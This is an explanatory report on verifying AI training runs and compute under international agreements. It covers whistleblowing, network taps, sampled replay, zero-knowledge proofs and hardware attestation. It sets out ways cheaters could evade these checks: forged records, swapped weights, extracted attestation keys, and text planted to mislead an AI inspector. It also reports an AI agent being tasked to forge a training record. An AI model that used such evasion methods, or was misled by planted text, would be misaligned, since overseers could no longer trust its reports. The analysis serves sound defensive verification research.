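Several layers of inspection can cover each other's gaps. A power meter can show whether a data centre's electricity use fits its declared work, but it can't confirm by itself that the work ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) therefore has to assume that it did. Rerunning samples of the work could confirm that assumption.

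The human layers need little new technology, so states could start using them quickly. They rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on leading models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not including all the staff who build and maintain the data centres. Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had told inspectors. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them.

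These layers also protect the technical ones. An engineer who knew that a chip's design had been secretly changed, or who had helped bypass a tap, could report it. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several approvals and leaves a paper trail, which means many people at the manufacturer would know about it.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

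A violator could defeat the human layers by employing a few carefully vetted people and keeping them under surveillance. This will become easier if AI systems take over the engineering. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by about 2028. Baker and colleagues reply that people would still run the organisations and maintain the buildings. They also suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations. A government could remove that training, but the person who removed it might disclose this.

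### How much of this exists

Cankaya's complete system was still a design in 2026, but some of its parts resemble existing technology. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University programmed a switch to remove hidden signals from traffic. Nobody has built the simpler, hard-wired version of that switch that a treaty would probably require, and Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed.

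Amodo Design, an engineering company, is working on some of the missing parts. It is studying whether simple optical splitters can work on the fastest links inside a data centre. The answer will largely determine whether inspectors can afford to tap those links. The company has also run experiments in verifiably wiping a machine's memory. The inspector fills the memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, then asks for pieces of the data at unpredictable moments to check that it is still there. Cankaya describes this work as early-stage.

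To interpret the records, Hausenloy and Li have built an AI inspector using Anthropic's Claude. It uses power, temperature and similar data to judge whether a machine was training a model or running one. A cheating operator could try to plant text that misleads such an inspector, and it is not yet known how well the inspector would resist this.

Forecasts differ mainly in how much effort they assume. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected that the technical layers could be circumvented until research had progressed substantially. Changing the chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Cankaya wants equipment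 that inspectors can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, largely because new chips would take so long.

Few people are doing the work. There are "barely 50" worldwide on some optimistic counts, according to Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The equipment is also expensive. A leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions.

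Fist and colleagues' report of August 2026 followed an open letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They recommend that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would pay for research, lend out test hardware and coordinate the building of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. They also want research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. For the foundation's programme, they point to $1.5 billion it has already set aside to support new research organisations.

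The most useful proposal from Fist and colleagues may be a contest, which Lucid Computing and others are developing. Each team would run a small cluster under a mock agreement, for example one that allows it to run models but not to train them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught and for proving that another team had cheated. This would test the verification methods against people who want to defeat them, which most work so far has not done. Fist and colleagues concede that even a good contest would fall short of what a state's intelligence service could attempt.

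### Hidden data centres

Taps and sealed facilities are no use in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Shavit would use the directory of chips to find secret data centres, since they need chips that somebody made and sold. This works best for new chips, because governments may be unable to find some of those sold before tracking began. Inspectors could not reliably detect a training run small enough to use only the missing chips.

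Baker and colleagues would add satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. They admit that inspectors would still have difficulty finding a well-hidden site, such as one underwater. But few companies have built underwater data centres, and hiring one would add people who could reveal the site. Fist and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to start mapping foreign computing power now, partly because governments may want an agreement before the technical methods are ready.

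A developer could also use newer methods for training over the internet to spread a run over several sites, making each site less conspicuous. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models. To detect a run that uses a few chips from each of several owners, Shavit suggests sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner. The estimate of 232 inspectors already assumes this sampling. Under Cankaya's design, traffic between known sites would have to cross the taps, so splitting a run among them could leave more evidence, but undeclared sites would remain a problem.

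### False alarms, costs and refusals

Inspectors can't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about ambiguous technical evidence. But if inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheat can blame the equipment. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system beforehand to learn its usual faults, and agree on steps that reveal more and more data until they find the cause. The draft doesn't specify those steps, which may be the hardest part to negotiate because an operator would have to reveal the most when it was already under suspicion.

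The cost depends on how precise the inspectors want to be. Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Nvidia alone probably shipped at least 1.5 million H100 chips in 2024. One device per rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These percentages are targets, and nobody has yet built enough of the system to measure the cost.

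The inspected government must also let the inspectors in and keep supplying data. Shavit and Cankaya assume an opponent who wants to cheat while appearing honest. Shavit argues that refusing an inspection would be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation. Treating refusal this way would deter a government that values the agreement, but one that has decided to leave can turn the inspectors away. Other governments would then know that something was probably wrong, but not what that government had trained.

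Intelligence agencies could still investigate, but they often can't publish their evidence without exposing their sources. Other countries would then have to decide whether to take the accusing government's word.

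## Whether a training run can be proved from its records

An accusation would be easier to judge if the accused developer could prove how it trained its model. If the proof were easy to check, it would also matter less who certifies a run, because a customer, a registry or a rival government could each check the same evidence without trusting the party that supplied it. The proof would have to support claim (b), that the weights came from this run, and claim (c), that the run used the stated data, code and computing.

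Training the model again and comparing the weights is not a workable way to prove a large run, because repeating it would be very expensive and the weights would probably differ anyway. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like the one that produced Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights.

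The order of addition affects rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the long sums that make up most of training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons why the weights differ. Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, and different types of chip draw different random numbers from the same seed. If an auditor ignored small differences, a dishonest developer could hide a small change at every step.

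### Making a run repeatable

Most training software has a deterministic mode, in which one machine gives the same result every time. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wanted different kinds of chip to produce identical results, down to the last bit. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and treats near-zero numbers the same way on every chip. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and keeps the training data in the same order however many machines share the work.

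Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 48 H100 chips for about four weeks. It published the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with an ordinary graphics card can replay a step and compare its hash with the published one. Replaying the whole run on one card isn't feasible, so Gensyn hopes many people will each check a few steps.

Gensyn estimates that its method makes training about five times slower. On the full cluster, standard software processed 1,136,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and Gensyn's processed 217,500. Hashing the entire training state at every step cut this to 169,400, so the released run was almost seven times slower than a standard run. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and OPEN-1B does worse on standard tests. The method also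 suits only developers who are willing to publish their data and checkpoints, and the library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is proprietary.

Repeatability seems to add much less overhead if the auditor can use the same kind of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s with deterministic settings, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit.

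### Checking a sample of the steps

An auditor who can repeat training steps exactly can check a run by repeating only some of them. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and co-authors proposed in 2021, the developer periodically saves the state of the run. The auditor replays some of the training between saved states, favouring the parts where the weights changed most, and checks that the results come close to the recorded ones. Fang and co-authors reported in 2023 that developers could forge such records.

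Also in 2023, Choi and co-authors, including Shavit, proposed proofs of training data. A model temporarily fits examples unusually well just after training on them, so an auditor can test whether each checkpoint had recently been trained on the data that the developer lists for that point. The test is fairly fast, but as *Training Witnesses* points out, a model can pass it even if it was also trained on undeclared data.

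*Optimistic Verifiable Training* (Srivastava and co-authors, 2024) presents a method that controls rounding so that an auditor can repeat the training. The developer's result stands unless the auditor disputes it. Liang, Guo and colleagues note in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that the method still requires a third party able to redo the training.

Later schemes mostly choose steps at random, which lets the auditor calculate the chance of missing a fraud. Suppose k steps are false and the auditor replays each step with probability p. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and the choices are independent, so:

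probability that all k escape = (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 100 false steps all go undetected about 37% of the time, and 500 do so about 0.7% of the time. These odds depend on the number of false steps, not the length of the run, so sampling works badly when there are few of them. Ten false steps would all go undetected 90% of the time, and the auditor would have to replay about 26% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This is a serious limitation because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, an attacker can plant a backdoor with only a few examples.

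The formula holds only if the developer commits to its records before it learns which steps the auditor will replay. Otherwise it could carry out only those steps honestly. An abandoned run also has to count as a failure, because otherwise the developer could keep starting again until it passed. With 100 false steps and p = 1%, a cheating developer would pass about once in every three attempts.

A developer could also use a single false step to replace the whole model with weights from another run, then train honestly from there. Every later step would follow correctly from the one before, so an auditor who replayed 1% of steps and checked each one separately would miss the swap 99 times in 100.

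One remedy is to replay suspicious steps more often. In *ReplayAudit*, the developer reports how much the model's error and weights changed at each step, and the auditor takes extra samples where the changes look unusual. In test runs of 200 steps, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 steps that the developer had skipped. Compared with random sampling, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, and raised it by 38% in a test with skipped steps. The developer supplies the figures, so it could falsify them to make a false step look ordinary, and the auditor would discover this only by replaying that step.

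### Training Witnesses

Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma designed the system in *Training Witnesses* so that random replay would take few enough resources for routine use. They mainly want researchers to be able to trust each other's published results without repeating expensive runs. A recording program runs alongside the training program on the developer's machines and builds a chained record in five stages.

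1. Before training, it records the starting weights, a hash of the training code and a number that identifies this attempt.
2. At each step, it records a hash of the data and short summaries of the weights and of the optimiser's state, meaning the running averages that help to set the size of each change.
3. After the step, it records summaries of the new weights and the new state.
4. It then makes a random draw that depends on everything recorded so far and on a secret. In 1% of cases it repeats the step with the declared code and compares the results.
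5. It signs the record, which includes the hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key before the next step.

Because the records are chained, the developer cannot change or remove one without breaking those after it. The weights at the end of each step must also match those at the start of the next. The records include hashes of short stretches of the training text, so an outsider can check whether a given document was used or left out. Earlier methods, which relied on what a model remembers, could at best show that it was trained on a given text.

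The main new idea is the summary of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Hashing every weight at every step is slow, and in Gensyn's run it took about six seconds of each 28-second step. The recording program instead multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns, then hashes the much smaller result. If a row has 4,096 weights and the random table has 41 columns, a change to the row leaves the result the same only if it satisfies 41 equations at once. To do that, a cheat must alter at least 42 weights in the row by exactly the right amounts.

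Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes. Their result for dishonest runs depends on the kind of cheating. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and a replay compares that state in full. The formula (1 − p)^k then applies.

The guarantee is much weaker if the developer edits the weights directly, leaves the optimiser's state unchanged and balances the edits so that the sketch stays the same. A replay can then detect the edit only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the developer alters g of the model's W weights, the chance of catching the edit at a given step is p × g/W. With p = 1% and 42 altered weights in a model of two billion, that chance is about two in ten billion. The theorem therefore gives almost no protection against this attack, and the case for the system depends on experiments.

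In the main experiment, Liu and Sharma attacked their own sketch on a model with 100 million weights. They searched for edits that would change the model's answers on chosen text without changing the sketch or the model's ordinary behaviour. The sketch detected every edit they reported, apparently because ordinary rounding was enough to change it. Large changes to the chosen answers also damaged the model's performance on normal text. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one type of attack on a small model.

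The tests of altered data are stronger. Liu and Sharma swapped, added and removed training sequences, then replayed 1% of the training steps. When they altered as much data as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system almost always caught the changes. The detection rates closely matched the theory. Choi and co-authors' method did not reliably detect added data.

With the system, training models of 100 million to 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The largest model was split across two H100 chips. The timings cover about 100 million tokens, whereas OPEN-1B trained on roughly 400 billion. Llama 3.1 is 200 times larger than the largest model tested, so the overhead on a leading developer's cluster remains unknown.

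Checking the finished record takes one processor core and no graphics chip, because the recording program has already done the replays on the developer's machines. The outsider therefore has to trust that program. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to hide its signing keys, and they assume that the developer can't alter it, imitate it or extract its code. A developer who obtained these keys could sign the record of a run that never happened.

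Liu and Sharma tested this assumption by giving an AI agent, Kimi K3, the program and asking it to produce a false record. It failed after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise and don't claim that the scrambled program is fully secure. Their proofs assume something stronger, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The 1.19 figure comes from the scrambled version, so nobody has yet shown the low overhead and the strong guarantee together. The scrambled version may be good enough for a research leaderboard, where cheating brings little reward, but a government or a developer with a $100 million model would have the resources to spend months reverse-engineering the program.

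### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the trusted program and the need to show anyone the data. The developer commits to its data and weights, then proves that a training step was computed from them. In each step, the model makes predictions, backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

The developer first rewrites the step as a huge set of equations in whole-number arithmetic. It must then convince the checker that it knows values that satisfy them all. Many of these equations are long sums, and a method called sum-check works well for those. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A false total has only a tiny chance of passing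 all of them. The developer can usually derive the random numbers from a hash and publish the whole proof at once.

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proof must account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. For one fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-weight model, the values take up about 2.9 terabytes, and the prover can fit them onto one chip only by handling one layer at a time. AI chips are also much less suited to the proof's arithmetic than to arithmetic on the short, approximate numbers used in training.

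Early systems therefore handled only very small models. In 2023, Garg and co-authors proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Kaizen, a 2024 system, could handle VGG-11, a fairly old image classifier. Later systems handled language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small tables added to them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves all three parts of a LoRA step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties the result to a public starting model and a committed dataset.

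| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | a full training step | VGG-11 | about 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | a LoRA step | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | a LoRA step | not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | a finished model's score | 13 billion weights | about 2 minutes for the main operations |

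Although the last system's name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training", it proves only how a finished model scored on a test. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. Because the proof doesn't cover training, a longer training run doesn't make it harder to produce. The proof can support part of claim (d), about behaviour, but not (b) or (c).

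None of these systems proves the full training of a large language model. A *VeriLoRA* proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it verifies. At that rate, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost around $100 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that is 500 times higher.

Existing systems also convert the model to whole numbers before proving anything, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that ordinary training performs. Faster computers won't fix this, but *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses it in theory, with a method that lets both sides round their numbers. The method accepts any answer close enough to the exact one and, with high probability, rejects any answer too far from it. The precision proved sufficient grows roughly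 in proportion to the number of successive layers in the calculation. The 16-bit numbers common in training may not be precise enough, and the method hasn't been tested in a working system.

### A plan for the largest runs

In a blueprint published in June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could work for the largest models if auditors checked samples of the actual calculation instead of an entire converted version.

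1. The developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain.
3. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic between machines. Without this outside record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
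4. The auditor chooses a step and some entries at random. The developer repeats the step and feeds the values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which checks them against the hashes and checks the arithmetic, including the rounding.

The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and never sees the weights or the data. This differs from the inspectors' recomputation described earlier, in which machines inside a sealed facility repeat the work.

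The sampling formula applies here to the entries within a step. If at least 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks all miss them is at most about 10^−20. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that probability rises to about 63%. The blueprint relies on its other records to catch such small changes, and acknowledges that this part of the argument is not a theorem.

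The auditor also samples the steps. In the suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps, only ten steps get a full proof, and thousands of cheaper checks cover single operations and layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the plan would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million budget. A full proof of one step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours.

Checking only the amount of computing could be much cheaper. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half of its steps would use undeclared text. Checking the inputs of seven random steps would then miss the undeclared text less than 1% of the time. The blueprint puts the cost of checking a run against a computing threshold at $15,000 to $25,000. Such a check would remove much of the need to estimate how busy a developer's chips were.

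Most of the overhead figures are projections. Only the 1.6% to 8.2% for deterministic training was measured, on a model about 60 times smaller than Llama 3.1. The blueprint estimates another 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing. It describes the total as "single-digit-percent", though its own table gives a range of about 2% to 10%. Splitting each layer across the chips in a server, as large runs often do, would add more overhead until somebody writes faster software. The deterministic settings now available cut the speed of traffic between the chips by 64% to 89%.

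They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication with rounding; a cheaper proof of each multiplication; a proof of backpropagation |
| Repeatable arithmetic | faster deterministic software for attention, a central part of language models; a standard way to describe how each type of chip rounds |
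| Outside evidence | an open network tap that is fast enough; a way to match network traffic to the model's values; a witness inside each server; a way to tell hardware errors from cheating |
| Other kinds of training | models that use only some of their weights for each token; reinforcement learning; runs across several sites |
| Tools | a converter from ordinary training code to the formal description |

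Backpropagation is the riskiest part. Nobody has proved it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and the blueprint's first target is a model with only a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle in proving backpropagation would force them to redesign the system. Reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights at a time are also pressing problems, because the basic design doesn't cover them and leading developers increasingly depend on both.

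Hardware errors would complicate any scheme based on exact replay. The blueprint estimates that chips make between 100 and 1,000 undetected errors during a run the size of Llama 3.1's. If each error affects a different step, an auditor who replays 1% of the steps should expect between one and ten mismatches even when the developer is honest. Rejecting any run with a mismatch would therefore fail most honest runs, but allowing some mismatches would let a dishonest developer falsify some steps and still pass.

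### What would settle the question

The most convincing evidence would be a complete run at the scale of a leading model, checked by an outsider who relied on neither the developer's word nor software the developer could have altered. The outsider should have the developer's commitments before choosing what to check. A separate team should also try to cheat by adding data, skipping steps and swapping in weights from another run, to show how much the outsider catches and at what cost.

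Smaller experiments could change the odds sooner. A proof of backpropagation for a million-weight model would remove the largest technical doubt about the blueprint, though it would be little guide to the cost of a proof for a model with 405 billion weights. Running Liu and Sharma's system with a zero-knowledge virtual machine in place of the scrambled program would show how much of the system's speed depends on that program. Professional security testers could also spend a few months attacking the scrambled program.

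Even if a developer could prove a training run entirely from its records, a third party would still have to receive the developer's hashes before anyone chooses the checks. A registry that only dates and publishes hashes could do this. The checks could be chosen using a public source of random numbers, as in the full design of *ReplayAudit*. But a developer can prove only the runs it records, so inspectors would still have to look for unrecorded runs.

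## Whether attestation by hardware can be trusted

An outsider who relies on a record from *Training Witnesses* must trust the program that produced it on the developer's machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could protect that program and sign a report of the software it had loaded. Anyone who trusted the chip could then trust the record without having to trust the developer or the compute provider. Proposals for governing AI often rely on such hardware mechanisms, but Ansari finds that they are largely unexamined in engineering terms.

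### How a chip's report reaches an outsider

Early TEEs protected one program at a time and had little memory. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Ordinary software can run inside it without changes. The provider's hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines, still starts the protected machine and handles its disks and network, but can read the machine's memory only in encrypted form. On an Intel server, attestation takes six steps.

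1. In the factory, the manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into the chip. The chip uses this key to certify other keys, called attestation keys, that will sign its reports.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes what it loads, which engineers call measurement. Each new piece of software updates a register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the new piece). The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded.
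3. A program inside the virtual machine asks for a report. It can add a little data of its own, such as a hash of some weights or a random number that the outsider supplied. The processor combines this with the measurements and adds a tag that only it can compute.
4. A separate protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks the tag and signs the report with an attestation key.
5. A chain of certificates links that key to Intel's root key.
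6. The outsider checks the signature and the certificates, looks for her random number to make sure the report isn't an old one, and compares the measurements with the values she expects. She also checks that the chip's firmware has no known flaws.

To know what values to expect, she needs the software's source code and a way to build exactly the same program, or she has to trust someone who has done so. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at MIRI, notes that such repeatable builds are still unusual and may be especially hard for AI companies, whose code is complex and often secret. The measurement can also have gaps. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service, it heavily emphasised settings that could change the software's behaviour without changing the measurement.

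Most training computation happens on graphics chips, which the processor can't measure. Nvidia's H100 therefore measures its own firmware and signs a report with its own secret key, backed by a certificate chain that ends at Nvidia. The hypervisor gives the protected virtual machine sole access to the graphics chip. The two then agree on temporary keys, which encrypt everything that passes between them and tie the connection to that particular chip. A program in the virtual machine collects the chip's report and adds it to the evidence that the processor signs. The outsider checks both certificate chains. If the provider had attached an ordinary graphics chip, the chip's report would be missing.

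### Attesting a training job

The system in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) combines the reports in this way, on an Intel server with one H100, to attest particular jobs. For training, its report contains hashes of the dataset, the model's layout, the settings, the tokenizer and the finished weights, and the measurement of the virtual machine covers the training code. The signature therefore ties one set of weights to the data and code that produced it. This would support claims (b) and (c), about the run and what went into it, without revealing the data or the weights.

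Large datasets don't fit into protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk. The provider could change a document there after the system hashes the dataset but before the model trains on it. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record at the moment the training program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

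The system turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime. If the numbers were 3, 5 and 7 and the prime were 11, the product would be 105 and the remainder 6, in whatever order the numbers were multiplied. The system computes each number from both the record and its position in the dataset, so nobody can swap two records on the disk unnoticed.

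The table gives times for datasets on disk, except for compression, which uses no dataset.

| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| training GPT-2, 124 million weights | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| fine-tuning Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| compressing the same Llama model | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| testing it on a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
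| a chat session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| attesting one answer by itself | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| calculating statistics on a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |

Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the job, so it adds little relative to the total time when a job does a lot of work on each record. Training a larger model should therefore lower the percentage overhead. The comparison machine was also running TDX, so the figures exclude TDX's own overhead.

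For compression, a PAL\*M report contains the hashes of the original weights and the compressed copy, along with the settings. A recipient who trusted the hardware could check where her copy came from without repeating the compression. This is useful for the quantised copies that Liu and Tsai examined, which outsiders couldn't reproduce from the original weights.

The experiments provide little evidence about runs spread over many machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could report on its own share of the data, but leave to future work how to check all those reports or deal with a corrupted machine. They also used a program called Tamarin to prove that someone who controls the server's software can't forge a report. The proof assumes that the chips work as their makers describe. It doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which are clues, such as timing,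 that an attacker can use to work out a secret.

### What a launch report leaves out

Many TEE systems produce their attestation report when the program starts. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) argues that a report made at launch provides little evidence about the finished model. The paper studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a joint model while each keeps its own data. A hospital could start the agreed program, pass the check, and then, in one round of training, skip the step that removes personal information. Its launch report would still be the same as that of a hospital that followed every step.

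One proposal is to create a signed record for every step, containing hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links each output to the step that used it, building a graph from the finished model back to the datasets. If someone alters data between two steps, the hashes don't match and a link is missing. If someone skips a step, the graph has the wrong shape. Keeping these records reduced training speed by less than 12%.

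Guo and colleagues also object that attestation depends on secrecy even when nobody needs the data to be secret. Intel's quoting enclave keeps its signing key in protected memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can forge reports. They propose an "exclave", which protects a program from interference but not from being read. Its only secret is a signing key, held in a separate security processor. Building one would require changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, so they tested a stand-in with slightly weaker guarantees. They assume that nobody physically extracts keys from the security processor.

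PAL\*M partly answers the first objection because it reports on a job's inputs and outputs after the job has run. But a software flaw could still let an intruder replace the weights after the system has hashed them. Members of the same team took up this problem in November in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). They want to show a customer that the model she requested produced her answer, and that nothing else wrote to that answer. They are concerned about a provider whose software quietly sends some questions to a smaller model.

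EVOLVE rewrites the program before it runs. Nearly every instruction that writes to memory, and every jump to an address the program computes as it runs, must then pass through a small monitor. The monitor blocks code outside the requested model from writing to the answer. It also keeps four flags, which record whether the job started, whether it finished, and whether any forbidden write or jump occurred. The chip signs the flags together with the input and the answer, and the evidence counts only if all four flags are good.

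In tests of EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, and 3.73 times as long in the worst case. The models classify things such as flowers and tumours, and the largest is 29 megabytes. They all ran on an ordinary processor, and the researchers didn't test training. EVOLVE also can't detect what a graphics chip writes to its own memory, so it couldn't yet monitor the most important part of a large training run.

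### Releasing weights to approved machines

Attestation can also control who gets to use a model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells TEE-based computing, released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest for developers whose customers want to run a valuable model on their own machines. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a machine that needs the decryption key requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. It then returns a report that covers the challenge, the measurement of its software and a temporary key. The broker checks the certificates, their revocation status and the freshness of the report. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested program can open it.

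OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, and all of them pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. They therefore show only that the program follows its own rules. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary process, with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has carried out the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. A developer would still have to test the machines it meant to approve.

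Help Net Security points out that a valid signature can't show whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. This is a more serious limit, and it applies to every system in this section.

### Who can reach the machine

In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines they had physical access to, with equipment costing under $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they then signed an Intel report full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The security news site SC Media reported that such keys could also defeat the protections on Nvidia's graphics chips. The processor's signature ties its attestation report to the graphics chip's, so someone with the processor's key can forge that link.

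Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that physical attacks of this type remain "out of scope", meaning that it doesn't design its TEEs to resist them. AMD took the same position, and neither company planned a fix. According to the forum post, new firmware can't repair the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware does.

In September 2026, researchers from three universities and Google announced a different physical attack, which let them forge attestations on Intel machines with a device costing under $200. Intel and AMD again said that the attack fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

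The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) disagrees with the manufacturers in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. TEEs are meant to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so he thinks physical access is exactly the threat they should withstand. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. The cloud company locks its buildings, and it would lose a lot of business if customers caught it stealing keys.

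Trusting the provider not to tamper with its hardware is much less reasonable when certifying a training run, where the question is often whether to believe the provider. The provider has physical access to its own servers, and it may own part of the developer, which would give it a motive to tamper. Spending $1,000 on an attack is also trivial compared with the cost of a large run. Hardware attestation therefore doesn't remove the need to trust the provider, though it still helps protect against tampering by others.

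| Who might lie | What hardware attestation adds |
|---|---|
| a developer that rents its machines | a good deal: it would need a software flaw or the provider's help |
| an intruder or administrator without physical access | a good deal, as long as the software and firmware are sound |
| a compute provider, or a developer that owns its data centre | little: it can reach the chips |
| a chip maker, or a government that can give it orders | nothing: it can certify false keys |

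Developers that train in their own data centres therefore gain least from attestation. An outside guard on the building would help, but the guard would also need to know that a report came from a machine in that building, which attestation doesn't normally show. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send her data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected WhatsApp's private AI service, among others.

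### Who can certify a key

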